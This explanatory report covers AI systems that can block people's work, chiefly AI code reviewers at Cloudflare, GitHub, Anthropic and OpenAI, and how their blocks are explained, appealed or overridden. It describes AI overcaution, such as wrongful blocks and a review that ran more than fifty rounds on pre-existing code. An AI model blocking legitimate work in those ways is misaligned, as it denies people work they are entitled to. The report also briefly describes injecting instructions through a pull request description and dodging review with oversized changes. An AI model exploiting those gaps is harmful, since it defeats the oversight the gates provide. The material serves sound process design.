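# Contesting an AI system's veto over people's work: explanations, appeals and overrides

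## What it means for an AI system to hold a veto over people's work

A veto over work is the power to stop it at a gate, a point it must pass before it goes forward. Editors hold this power over articles, and building inspectors hold it over houses. Some organisations now give it to AI systems. If the system reads a person's work and reports a fault, the work is held until that person fixes the fault or someone lifts the block. The practice is easiest to observe in software teams, where the gates are explicit and most decisions leave a record.

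### How a code change reaches users

A software team keeps its code in a shared store called a repository. A developer who wants to change something works on a separate copy, saves the changes in small steps (commits) and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add those commits to the shared code. The hosting service GitLab calls this a "merge request". Colleagues read the proposal line by line and ask for corrections. When they are satisfied, someone merges it, adding the commits to the shared code. The change reaches customers only at deployment, when the team installs the new version on the machines that run the service, which can be minutes or weeks after the merge.

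Teams control merging and deployment with required checks, which are tests or reviews that must succeed before a change can go forward. On the code-hosting site GitHub, for instance, a team can keep the merge button inactive until every required check passes.

The older automatic checks are mechanical. They compile the program, or run it on inputs with known answers. When one fails, the author of the change can usually run the same check on their own machine and watch it fail. An AI reviewer works differently. A language model reads the change, along with whatever surrounding material the team supplies, and produces a judgement in prose: this query will be slow, this page lets strangers in. That is closer to a colleague's opinion than to a test result, and often there is nothing the author can run to settle a disagreement with it. (The author here is the person who answers for the change,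 whether they typed it or had a coding tool write it.)

An AI reviewer's power depends on what the team allows it to do. If it can only comment, the author of a pull request is free to ignore its remarks. If it can approve, it can supply the sign-off a change needs to go forward without a human reading it. If it can block, it can prevent the change from being merged. A team may grant the power to approve or to block without granting the other. Careless approval lets bad work in, while careless blocking keeps good work out. A team can also create a veto unintentionally by requiring the AI's approval before every merge, because the AI can then block a change simply by withholding approval.

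### Why teams are handing over the gate

AI tools produce code faster than people can review it. The best evidence comes from a Harvard working paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which used activity records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the paper could compare the change at each adopting firm with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted. In the August 2026 version, which covers 718 firms, adopting coding agents (tools that carry out long tasks with little supervision) raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of tasks that teams completed and deployed showed no significant rise, and the estimates rule out one larger than 12%. The extra code was held up in review, which took longer and drew more comments, and a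 larger share of changes needed revision.

A November 2026 revision extends the data to August of that year and covers 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports its finding that after a firm adopts agents, pull requests rise by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval rises by 56.1%. Of these firms, 79.1% have adopted AI review tools, though humans still do most of the reviewing. Hiring more reviewers would help less than it seems, because 82.8% of reviews come from people who already know the code, and that knowledge takes time to build.

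*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reached a similar result with a different method. It estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25, where zero means not at all. At 0.25, a large increase in AI-written code adds little to the software that ships if the human steps stay the same.

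Firms have responded in different ways. In Chen and Stratton's data, people mostly put more effort into review. According to Woodruff, the revised paper estimates that labour spent on review rose by 43.4% while labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a single company from January 2024 to April 2026, where people instead reviewed a smaller share of the work. The company's technology chief had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a review in which a human wrote a comment fell from about 39% to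 about 21%. Late in the period, the company began using AI review and automatic approval for some changes.

Quality at that company did not visibly collapse, and developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before. But that share is a coarse measure, and He and colleagues warn that it misses incidents and slow decay. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending for it, so it is a poor guide to the average firm, though it may be a better guide to where the pressure leads.

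A team might let an AI reviewer block changes, rather than only comment on them, to save human reviewers' time. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that using AI review was not correlated with less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. Teams that struggle most may also be quickest to try AI review, which would hide some benefit. Still, the result makes sense if the AI only comments, because a human must still approve the change and now has the AI's remarks to read as well. An AI reviewer saves human time only when its verdict decides what happens to a change, either by approving a harmless one or by sending a faulty one back before a colleague opens it. The developers in this study counted "pushing review burden upstream", towards the author, among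 the most useful strategies, and blocking a change does this.

Chen and Stratton's revised paper, as Woodruff describes it, simulates software output to 2031. In the simulation, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. That difference also gives managers a financial reason to want faster review. Woodruff worries that a dashboard showing time to approval looks the same whether people understand changes more quickly or a model approves another model's work.

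One industry survey suggests that rules have not kept up with practice. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 47% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. Only 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey, so the exact percentages warrant some caution. These counts also combine all kinds of AI review, from passing comments to hard blocks, so they are much stronger evidence of pressure towards vetoes than of how many vetoes exist.

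### A blocked fix, and the two ways to be wrong

In an invented example, an online shop is charging some customers twice. An engineer finds the cause in the payment service, the program that connects to the banks, and opens a pull request with a short fix that includes a new function for cancelling duplicate charges. The AI reviewer blocks the merge. Its stated reason is that the function never checks whether the caller has permission to cancel the charge, so a stranger could cancel somebody else's payment.

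The function does lack a permission check, but every request to the payment service first passes through a gateway, a program that rejects anyone without the right permissions. The AI reviewer didn't have the gateway's code, which is in a different repository. The report therefore describes the function accurately but is mistaken about the system as a whole, and the shop keeps charging people twice in the meantime.

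This is a wrongful block, or false positive, in which work that should have passed is blocked. The opposite error is a missed defect, or false negative, in which faulty work gets through. Suppose the gateway did not check permissions and the AI reviewer passed the fix anyway. The fix would stop the double charges but let any stranger with a little skill cancel payments.

A team can usually reduce missed defects by accepting more wrongful blocks, for example by telling the reviewer to block on weaker suspicion, and the reverse is also true. Wrongful blocks are easier to notice because the author knows about them at once and has good reason to complain. A missed defect may go unnoticed for months, and the people it eventually hurts may not know that a reviewer could have blocked it. A team that relies only on complaints will therefore tend to make its reviewer more lenient. Complaints are also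 a poor guide because authors object to correct blocks too.

### Four responses to a block

The engineer with the stalled fix has up to four things to work with, depending on what the team has set up.

An explanation gives the reasons for the block. If the only explanation is "Security problem found", the engineer has to guess what is wrong. If it specifies the function, the missing check and the attack the reviewer predicts, the engineer can see which fact would answer the objection.

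Reconsideration means the same AI system reviews its block again after the author replies. The engineer writes that the gateway checks permissions, perhaps attaching the relevant code, and the AI reviewer either withdraws its finding or keeps it. This takes minutes and involves nobody else, but it leaves the decision with the system whose judgement is in dispute.

In an appeal, the author asks someone else to decide whether the block was wrong. A security engineer might open the gateway's code, confirm that it covers the new function and rule against the AI reviewer.

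An override is a decision by an authorised person to let the work through despite the block, whether or not the block was right.

People easily confuse appeals with overrides, since both can end with the fix merged. An appeal settles a question of fact, in this case whether anything checks permissions before the function runs, while an override settles what to do now. If the gateway did not cover the new function, the AI reviewer would be right and an appeal should fail. Yet the manager in charge of the incident might reasonably let the fix through anyway, because double charges are hurting thousands of customers this afternoon, and have a colleague add the missing check before the evening. Conversely, the security engineer may agree that the AI reviewer made a mistake but have no authority to merge anything into the payment service.

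A successful appeal is evidence that the AI reviewer erred, and the team can use it to correct the reviewer. An override on its own is not evidence of error, because people override correct blocks for good reasons. If a team records both under one heading, it can't tell whether a high count reflects reviewer errors or a busy week in which people overrode correct blocks.

### What makes a decision contestable

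Contestability is the degree to which a person can challenge a decision on its substance and bring about a different one. In 2022 a group of design researchers identified five features of contestable AI from a review of the academic literature. They were considering automated decisions about people in general, but the features apply fairly easily to a software team.

| Feature | What it provides | In a software team | Who plays the part |
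|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Limits on what the AI system can do alone | The reviewer may block only for listed kinds of fault; a second model rereads each block, and any disagreement goes to a person | The platform team that sets up and maintains the reviewer |
| Interactive controls | Ways to correct or override a decision, or to add missing context | An override button; a note to the reviewer that the gateway checks permissions | Senior engineers hold the override; authors add context |
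| Explanations | How the system reached the decision, and why the decision is justified | The line at fault, the rule and the predicted harm | The platform team designs them; authors use them |
| Intervention requests | A route to a human who can change the decision | An appeal to a security engineer | The author asks; the security engineer decides |
| Tools for scrutiny | Records for judging the system as a whole | Logs of blocks, model versions and the outcomes of appeals | Auditors and other teams |

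The framework requires more of some features than their names suggest. An explanation has to include a justification, because describing how a model reached its output does not show the author why a missing check should stop this particular change. A human who answers an intervention request needs the authority to change the decision and access to information beyond what the AI system supplied. In the payment example, a security engineer who could read only the AI reviewer's report would have no way to discover the gateway.

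Part of the underlying literature also holds that a machine cannot properly handle a challenge, because computation can answer "how" but not "why", and a real exchange of arguments needs a person on the other side. That view leaves little room for the AI to reconsider, but it predates AI reviewers that give reasons in prose and change their verdict when an author replies. Whether it still holds is now largely a matter for experiment. The framework is a good list of what to look for, but it is weak evidence that any item works, because it synthesizes academic papers, many of which did not test their proposals in practice.

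Software teams also differ from the framework's usual setting because their roles rotate. An engineer who writes a change one day may hold the override the next, and may even hold it over their own change. A bank's customer, by contrast, doesn't decide the bank's appeals.

### Who gets the last word

If nobody can undo the AI reviewer's block, the reviewer controls which changes can be made to the payment service. The platform team can reconfigure the reviewer or switch it off, which keeps people in control over weeks but doesn't help an engineer who needs to make a change this afternoon. Switching the reviewer off to let one change through also removes the protection from every other change.

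If anybody can undo the block, it checks nothing. The engineer is sure that the fix is safe, and is right, but an engineer who had forgotten about permissions would be just as sure and in just as much of a hurry. The engineer's confidence therefore cannot be the reason to lift the block. The team needs another way to tell the two cases apart, such as reading the gateway's code or asking a second person to judge, and any such check will take time while the shop keeps charging customers twice.

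## How an AI reviewer blocks a code change

Cloudflare, a company that speeds up and protects websites, lets an AI reviewer block its engineers from merging code. The company's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the steps in enough detail to follow a single pull request through them.

### One pull request through Cloudflare's reviewer

Suppose the online shop's fix for double charges went through this system, and that it changes forty lines in three files.

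A program that uses no language model first sorts the change by risk. Changes of up to 10 lines count as trivial and those of up to 100 as "lite", as long as they touch no more than 20 files. Anything above those limits gets a full review, as does any change to a file whose path suggests security, such as one in a folder named "auth" or "crypto". The shop's fix is 40 lines long, which would put it in the lite tier, and Cloudflare lists its security specialist only under the full tier. The folder where the engineer saved the file could therefore determine whether a specialist looks for missing permission checks. This example assumes the folder was "auth", so the fix gets a full review, as about 60% of reviews did in the system's first month.

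Before any model sees the code, the system removes files that would only add noise, such as lists of software versions and most code generated by other tools. Up to seven specialist language models then review the code at the same time. Each has its own instructions and can search the codebase for context. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases and the company's engineering standards, and one checks whether the team's notes for AI coding tools are still accurate.

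Much of these instructions covers what a specialist should ignore. The security specialist, for example, should report ways around a permission check or passwords left in the code, but not risks with unlikely preconditions, problems in old code that the change doesn't affect, or the lack of extra defences where the main ones are adequate. Cloudflare found that without such limits, the models produce so many speculative warnings that developers learn to ignore them.

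The specialist would probably report the missing check in the shop engineer's code, even though the gateway already checks permissions and the exclusion for extra layers of defence should apply. The gateway's code is in another repository, and Cloudflare says its reviewers regularly misjudge effects that cross from one system to another. The specialist would also have to rate the problem as "critical" (exploitable or certain to cause an outage), "warning" (a concrete risk or measurable regression) or "suggestion" (an improvement worth considering). The missing check would count as critical because the function seems to let strangers cancel payments.

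The findings go to a coordinator, a more capable model that merges duplicates and drops nitpicks, speculation and likely false alarms. If the coordinator is unsure about a finding, it can check the source code. In this case it would see no permission check in the function, just as the specialist did. Rereading the code can correct a careless mistake by the specialist, but it doesn't help when both models lack the same fact.

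The coordinator then applies a fixed table, in which "production" means the live service that customers use.

| What the coordinator is left with | Decision | Effect on the pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only trivial suggestions | Approved | The AI approves |
| Only suggestions | Approved with comments | The AI approves |
| Some warnings, but no risk to production | Approved with comments | The AI approves |
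| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Minor issues | The AI withdraws any approval it gave earlier |
| Any critical finding, or a risk to production | Significant concerns | The AI requests changes, which blocks the merge |

One critical finding puts the shop's fix in the last row. The engineer would typically learn this in about 3 minutes and 39 seconds, the median review time.

Cloudflare describes the table as biased towards approval, and the AI still approves an otherwise clean change that has a single warning. This means a real security hole gets approved if a specialist labels it a warning and the coordinator sees no risk to production. Applying the table also takes judgement, because the coordinator has to decide whether several warnings form a pattern and whether production is at risk, so two similar changes could end up in different rows. An author who objects to a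 block will usually be disputing one of these judgements, since few people would argue that an exploitable hole should be merged.

The coordinator's prompt also includes the pull request description, which the engineer writes. An engineer could type the markers that separate the description from the coordinator's instructions, then add their own instructions. Cloudflare strips out those markers, which prevents a forged instruction from passing as a genuine one, but a description can still mislead the coordinator in ordinary prose.

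When the author pushes new commits, the system reviews the change again with access to its earlier findings and closes those the author has fixed. A reply from the author can also close a finding. A human reviewer can force an approval, whatever the AI found, by commenting "break glass".

### The first thirty days

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests, an average of 2.7 each. It produced 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. Cloudflare deliberately kept this rate low. The reviews cost an average of $1.19 each, or roughly $156,000 for the month.

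There were probably fewer separate faults than findings. The system has to repeat an unfixed finding at every new review, so a fault that stays unfixed for three reviews may well count three times.

Cloudflare's breakdown of the findings by specialist adds up to 145,207, some 14,000 short of the headline total, and Cloudflare doesn't explain the gap. About 5% of these findings are critical, 40% are warnings and 55% are suggestions. By Cloudflare's figures, 8.6% of the code-quality specialist's findings are critical, although Cloudflare writes that the security specialist has the highest proportion, at 4%. The code-quality specialist also accounts for 6,460 of the 7,425 critical findings, or 87%. If these figures are right, a blocked engineer at Cloudflare is usually arguing about an ordinary bug, and only occasionally about a security hole like the one in the shop's example.

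Cloudflare does not report how many times the system blocked a change. If each of the 7,425 critical findings had been on a different pull request, about 15% of pull requests would have been blocked at some point. The real share is presumably lower, since one pull request can have several critical findings and each may appear again at the next review. Cloudflare credits the system with "impressive accuracy" but does not publish how often its blocks were right. Its figures cover only volume, speed and cost.

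### How a written standard gains the power to block

Most of the specialists work from general instructions about what a fault looks like. The one that checks engineering standards works from a written rulebook, the Cloudflare Codex, and people decide rule by rule what it may block. Reimann explains the procedure in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*.

Any employee who knows the subject can propose a standard. Widening groups of reviewers comment on it, and the person responsible for that area of engineering gives the final approval. From then on the AI reviewer may point out departures from the standard, but only as advice. It gains the power to hold up work over them only when people take a second, separate decision to move the standard from "approved" to "enforced". Even then only the sentences containing MUST have this force. Those containing SHOULD remain recommendations.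 (Cloudflare takes both words from a convention used in internet standards, where MUST marks an absolute requirement and SHOULD allows exceptions for good reason.)

Under one of these standards, teams MUST document the format of their services' requests and responses in a particular way. This standard is at the approved stage in the extract that Reimann prints, so an engineer who skips the documentation gets a comment. If Cloudflare promoted the standard, the reviewer would respond to the same omission by withholding approval or blocking the merge, depending on severity, even if the code and the model were unchanged.

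This is a fairly strong form of human control, because it comes before any particular dispute. The waiting period gives teams time to absorb a new requirement and to find out if it is a bad one before it holds up anyone's work. A written requirement also helps the blocked author, who can read the MUST sentence and argue that it doesn't cover this case, rather than having to dispute a general prediction that a query will be slow. Each sentence keeps a permanent identifier, which Cloudflare uses in handling exceptions.

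Cloudflare has started to move rules that are simple enough to test mechanically from the language model to a linter, a program that scans code for fixed patterns. Engineers had complained about waiting minutes for the AI reviewer, then waiting again after each correction. A linter runs in milliseconds on the engineer's own machine. It also settles most disagreements about whether the code breaks a rule, though not about whether the rule is sensible.

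By August 2026 the reviewer had flagged close to 230,000 departures from the standards. Reimann opens by saying that it "blocked 16,000 merges" over four months, but later gives the figure as almost 16,000 violations that caused the reviewer to withhold approval. These figures measure different things, since a single merge can involve several violations. Withholding approval is also weaker than blocking, and the decision table lists the two in separate rows. A change without the AI's approval can still go through if the team's rules accept a colleague's approval instead.

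The second description is probably accurate, since Reimann explains there that the number counts violations of MUST sentences in enforced standards. If so, about 7% of the violations had any effect on approval and the rest were advice. The number of merges that the standards stopped is unknown, and probably well below 16,000.

### When withholding approval amounts to a veto

Many teams require a certain number of approvals before a pull request can merge, and some now let an AI give one of them. If the AI withholds its approval, the effect depends on who else can approve.

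In September 2026, GitHub gave administrators the option to let Copilot, its AI assistant, submit approvals that count towards the number a pull request needs (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*). The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. Even when it is off, every Copilot review includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but the assessment doesn't count as an approval. When the author pushes new commits, Copilot's approval lapses, as a human reviewer's would, and the author has to ask for another review.

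Copilot has no power to block a change in this arrangement, but it can still stop one if the shop requires an approval from someone other than the author. If Copilot doesn't approve the payment fix on a weekday, the engineer can ask a colleague. But on a Sunday night, when the only other engineer is on a plane, Copilot is the only approver left, and the fix can't go ahead without its approval.

The limit on files may make this more likely where Copilot can approve changes, because the team may stop arranging for a person to do it and have nobody available when Copilot declines. Where Copilot can't approve, the team knows it needs a person and has a reason to keep one available. Human review declined at the company that He and colleagues studied, which suggests that a team can lose its human approvers without deciding to do without them.

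Meta's RADAR and GreenLight, which serves the PyTorch machine-learning project, avoid the problem by sending a human any work that the AI does not clear. If the AI refuses work by mistake, the author has to wait in the ordinary queue, as they would have without the AI. This protects authors only as long as somebody is working through the queue.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved in the same direction as GitHub. Its Code Review tool did not approve pull requests when InfoQ (2026) reported on it in the spring. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Ship, which can review pull requests, fix them and approve those that a team's policy allows. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes it as three agents. Code Review looks for faults, PR Steward does the follow-up work on an open pull request, and Claude Approvals works out whose approval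 is still missing.

A team using Claude Approvals writes a policy file that sets how many people must approve a change to each part of the code. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, billing code might need two people, while test data might need one person once Code Review has passed it. If several rules cover a change, the strictest one applies. The system reads the policy from the repository's main branch, so an author cannot use a pull request to loosen the rules that apply to it. A status line tells the author what is missing, for example that one of two people has approved. An author who sees that the change needs approval from one more person, whoever that is, knows that arguing with the AI won't help.

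The Claude Approvals check can stop a merge only if the team makes it a required check on GitHub. In observe mode, the check shows what the policy would decide and normally doesn't delay any changes. Much like Cloudflare's "approved" stage, this lets a team see which changes a policy would catch before anyone has to wait for it.

Anthropic also warns that the gate checks very little under some settings. The author of a change can count as one of the required human approvers, so a policy that requires one person may be satisfied by the author alone. If GitHub requires only one approval, Claude's can meet that requirement. A rule that permits Claude to approve doesn't start a review, so Claude can approve unexamined code unless the team adds a condition. A few lines in a policy file determine whether the gate blocks a change or lets it through, and anyone who can merge changes to that file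 can alter them.

### Blocks without a human decision

On the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a change can't merge while an AI reviewer's finding is open. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) explains that several agents search each pull request for bugs and other agents then vote on each finding. A separate pass looks for security problems, and its open findings also block the merge. A classifier, a model that sorts changes by risk, decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

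Between June and September 2026, the number of pull requests this team merged more than doubled, and the share it later had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This is some evidence that the checks let few serious defects through, although the team was also changing other parts of its process, which may explain the drop in reversals. The figures don't show how often the checks blocked a change that should have merged, because only merged changes can be reversed.

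A review that never ends can wrongly block a change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request from this team that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. If every open finding blocks merging, and each round can raise new findings about old code, an author who fixes everything requested may still be no closer to merging. Cloudflare's instruction to ignore problems in unchanged code removes one cause of these loops.

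*OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (Four Signals, 2026), which summarises an article in the technology publication The New Stack, reports that every OpenAI engineer's pull request passes through an AI security review that can block the merge without human intervention. OpenAI's own earlier account, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), confirms that an AI reviews every pull request at the company, but calls it a support tool and does not mention a power to block. Neither text explains how an engineer would get a mistaken block lifted.

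Trębacz and colleagues do give a way of thinking about when an AI reviewer should speak up at all. They want to maximise the value of a finding, which they write as

*P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(human verification) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm)

where *P* is a probability and *C* a cost. A finding brings a saving if it is right and does damage if it is wrong, and in either case someone has to spend time checking it. On this basis OpenAI tuned its reviewer for precision, the share of its findings that are right, at some expense to recall, the share of real faults that it finds. The team's reasoning was that developers will bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms.

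Their formula for comments also shows why a block needs more certainty. If a fault would take two hours to repair later, a finding takes 15 minutes to check, and a false alarm in a comment wastes another 10 minutes, the comment is worth making whenever the reviewer is at least 19% likely to be right. If a false alarm in a block instead wastes four hours by holding up good work, the same finding is worth a block only above 71%. A reviewer that blocks on everything it would mention therefore blocks far too often.

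One argument for blocking a change instead of commenting on it is that authors can ignore comments. At OpenAI, they change their code in response to 52.7% of them. Some of the other comments were presumably right, and a block would have prevented the damage they warned about. When the possible damage is very large, this can justify a block on weaker suspicion. Cloudflare's table is roughly consistent with this reasoning, since it guarantees a block only for the problems that would do the most harm.

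Giving the reviewer more information reduces both kinds of error. Trębacz and colleagues compared a model that saw only the changed lines with one that could search the whole repository and run the code. The second caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, though even it could not have seen the shop's gateway.

### When the AI reviewer gives no verdict

An AI reviewer sometimes returns no review. In a status notice of 25 November 2026, *Elevated errors with Codex GitHub reviews and pull request merges*, OpenAI warned some users of its coding tool Codex that automated reviews might not arrive on their pull requests because of a disruption at GitHub. A team whose gate depends on such a review has to decide beforehand whether work goes through without the verdict, which is called failing open, or waits for it, which is called failing closed.

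Teams can end up with a gate that fails closed or fails open by accident. If the AI review is a required check on GitHub and its result never arrives, the pull request stays blocked, so the gate fails closed. It fails open if the AI only comments, because the code can then merge without the review, and perhaps nobody will notice.

GitLab's approval policies can require extra approvals in some cases, such as when a security scan finds a vulnerability. A fallback setting controls what happens when a rule is invalid or GitLab can't enforce it. Under "closed", the default, the pull request still needs the approvals, while "open" drops the requirement. Even under "closed", the author can still move forward by getting people to approve the change. If an AI check blocks a change because the check itself failed, and no person can approve the change instead, the author has no finding to respond to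 and no one to persuade.

Claude Code's automatic mode is stricter. An AI check judges whether the coding agent's proposed action is safe, and if the check cannot reach a judgement, Anthropic has the tool block the action and report that it could not evaluate it. Blocking one command usually does little harm, but blocking the shop's payment fix for the length of an outage means more customers are charged twice. A team that blocks changes when its AI reviewer fails therefore needs a way to release urgent work without the AI. Cloudflare's system looks for the "break glass" comment before the review starts, so the comment works even when the models are down.

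A less obvious danger of failing open is that large changes are more likely to make the review fail. A very large change can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, and Cloudflare's system doesn't retry such a review with another model because the limit would be the same. If the gate then failed open, the largest changes would escape review, and an author could deliberately avoid review by making a pull request big enough.

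Cloudflare has worked hard to make total failure rare. If a provider is overloaded, the system switches to an older model of the same family. Staff can turn off a whole provider, and running reviews switch away from it within five seconds. Each specialist also has a time limit, five minutes for most, so that a slow one can't hold up the rest. Some verdicts presumably rest on fewer specialists than planned as a result. If the security specialist runs out of time and the others find nothing, the system may fail open in a small way, approving the change without a security review while appearing to work.

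A reviewer can also be unable to decide even when it is running normally. Cloudflare's coordinator checks the source code when it is unsure and drops any concern that remains speculative, so it tends to approve changes when doubts are unresolved. RADAR and GreenLight instead send the change to a person, who can look up what the gateway does.

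## AI checks on documents, product launches, papers and apps

Anyone with access can settle the dispute over the shop's payment fix by looking up whether the gateway checks permissions. AI systems now also check design documents, product launches, research papers and phone apps. Some of the resulting disputes are just as easy to settle. In many others, the two sides agree on the facts but disagree about whether the work is good enough or safe enough, and neither can run a test to settle it.

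### Design documents and incident reports at Cloudflare

Cloudflare engineers often write a design document before they build something. An AI agent called the spec reviewer finds new documents and checks them against the Codex, the rulebook that the company's code reviewer also applies. It adds general advice on quality and architecture, then leaves a note on the document with a link to its findings. Reimann reports that between May and August 2026 the agent reviewed almost 600 documents in more than 3,200 runs, or about five per document. It rated 65% of its findings "major", 29% "minor" and 6% "critical".

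The spec reviewer's ratings are only recommendations, so an engineer who disagrees can start building. That is probably wise, because the findings can be hard to test. Suppose the shop's engineers propose to keep all payments in one database, and the agent warns that the design won't cope with growth. Nobody can test this, because the system doesn't exist yet and the answer depends on how many customers the shop will have in three years. But if the finding rests on an enforced MUST in the Codex, the code reviewer can later hold up the finished code for the same reason.

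For now, an author can edit the document or ask the agent to check it again. Cloudflare plans to let engineers discuss findings with the agent inside the document, and these discussions can change its assessment. It also plans to have the agent flag high-impact proposals for extra human review.

A second agent reads the incident reports that teams write after an outage or other failure. It checks that each report is complete, explains clearly what happened and proposes meaningful follow-up work. For severe incidents this review is mandatory, and a report doesn't count as complete until the team has addressed every finding. This agent does hold a veto, but over a document rather than a running service, so a wrongful block does less harm than in the payment example. Cloudflare has also used the veto very little. Of the more than 200 reports the agent has assessed, 93% covered incidents that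 were low-impact, internal or declared as a precaution, which leaves perhaps fifteen that could have been severe.

A team can easily check whether its timeline has a gap. It is harder to judge whether its follow-up work is meaningful, especially if the team believes that the outage was a freak event and needs no follow-up. Reimann doesn't explain whether a team can "address" a finding by giving reasons for rejecting it. If it can, somebody has to judge whether the reasons are good enough. Otherwise, the quickest way to finish the report is to promise work that nobody thinks is useful.

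### Product launches at Meta

Before Meta changes Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, it reviews whether the change could invade people's privacy, harm minors or spread falsehoods. People used to do almost all of these reviews, and a product team could not launch without the reviewers' approval. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, described internal documents that set out a plan to automate up to 90% of the reviews.

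Under this plan, the product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements the team must meet. The team then verifies that it has met the requirements and launches. A person reviews the project if it involves new risks or if the team wants more feedback, but human review is no longer the default. Allyn and Bond report that the product team decides whether to have one.

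The AI makes the decision, but it usually sets conditions rather than refusing. A team that finds a condition unreasonable can ask for a human review, which works much like an appeal. A team that gets easy conditions has no reason to ask, and the users who might suffer from the change don't know that the review took place. Human review on request will therefore correct the AI when it is too strict, but rarely when it is too lenient.

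Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-ticking that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic. She argued that a company that wants both speed and quality needs to use more AI, as long as people check it.

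Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. The internal documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Both could be true, since many changes to teenagers' accounts are trivial, but much then depends on who classes a change as low-risk. The AI system gets its information from a questionnaire that the product team fills in. Users in the European Union may have somewhat more protection, because Meta's Irish headquarters kept control of decisions about products and data there.

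In October 2025 Meta dismissed more than 100 people from its risk team, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer, describes the current process in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. AI now fills in key paperwork, scans proposals and code for problems and suggests remedies. Meta's stated goal is to make manual processes "the fallback — not the default". In most cases the AI does a first pass and experts double-check it for accuracy. Protti doesn't specify whether an expert checks each result before launch, which would make the AI's output a recommendation, or only a sample afterwards, which would mean the AI decides and people audit it. Meta reviews about 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, according to its *Privacy progress update*, so checking every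 one properly would take a lot of people.

The same update describes how Meta tries to turn judgements into rules. Senior experts decide novel cases, and the company writes their decisions down as requirements that later projects can reuse. The update's example is a requirement to delete a user's data within a set time after the user asks. A program can test that, and a team that disputes a finding can point to the result, but there's no such test for whether a feature will make teenagers unhappy. EPIC, a privacy organisation, argues that assessing such risks requires knowing who will use a product and in what circumstances. Even if experts supply this knowledge once and the AI only applies it, as Meta could answer, somebody still has to recognise when a new feature differs from the old case in a way that matters, which is the hardest part to automate.

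### Papers rejected after a software flag

In 2026 several large AI conferences desk-rejected papers after software had flagged a problem. In a desk rejection, the organisers turn a paper away for breaking a rule, whatever its scientific merit. ICLR (2026) and ACL looked for references to publications that don't exist, which language models sometimes invent. NeurIPS (2026) looked for AI-written text in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that ICML looked for peer reviews written with AI by people who had agreed not to use it. ICML then rejected papers that those reviewers had submitted.

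| Conference | Who confirmed the flag | Papers affected | What the author could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | At least three people for each flagged paper | No separate count; 779 desk rejections for all causes | Appeal |
| ACL | Programme chairs and senior area chairs | Over 100, all previously accepted | Submit again through the normal process |
| ICML | A person checked each of the 795 flagged reviews | 497 rejected | The announcement offers no appeal |
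| NeurIPS, stronger evidence | The chairs applied fixed thresholds | 178 rejected | No appeal in ordinary circumstances |
| NeurIPS, weaker evidence | The chairs reviewed any evidence the author sent | 123 faced rejection | Prove compliance by 15 June, or withdraw |

Few faults in a paper can be checked as objectively as a false reference. ICLR's software extracted each reference and searched for it in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign paper's title into English. The conference therefore used the software only to sort cases and had people confirm each one. If they still made a mistake, the author could win an appeal by producing the cited publication.

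Even so, checking a reference against a database settles only part of the dispute. ACL rejected papers that had already passed peer review, and some authors may have booked their travel. An author could accept that a reference was false and still think rejection was too harsh a penalty for an otherwise sound paper. At ICML the penalty had nothing to do with the paper's content, so revising the paper could not have saved it, and co-authors who had done nothing wrong lost their submission too.

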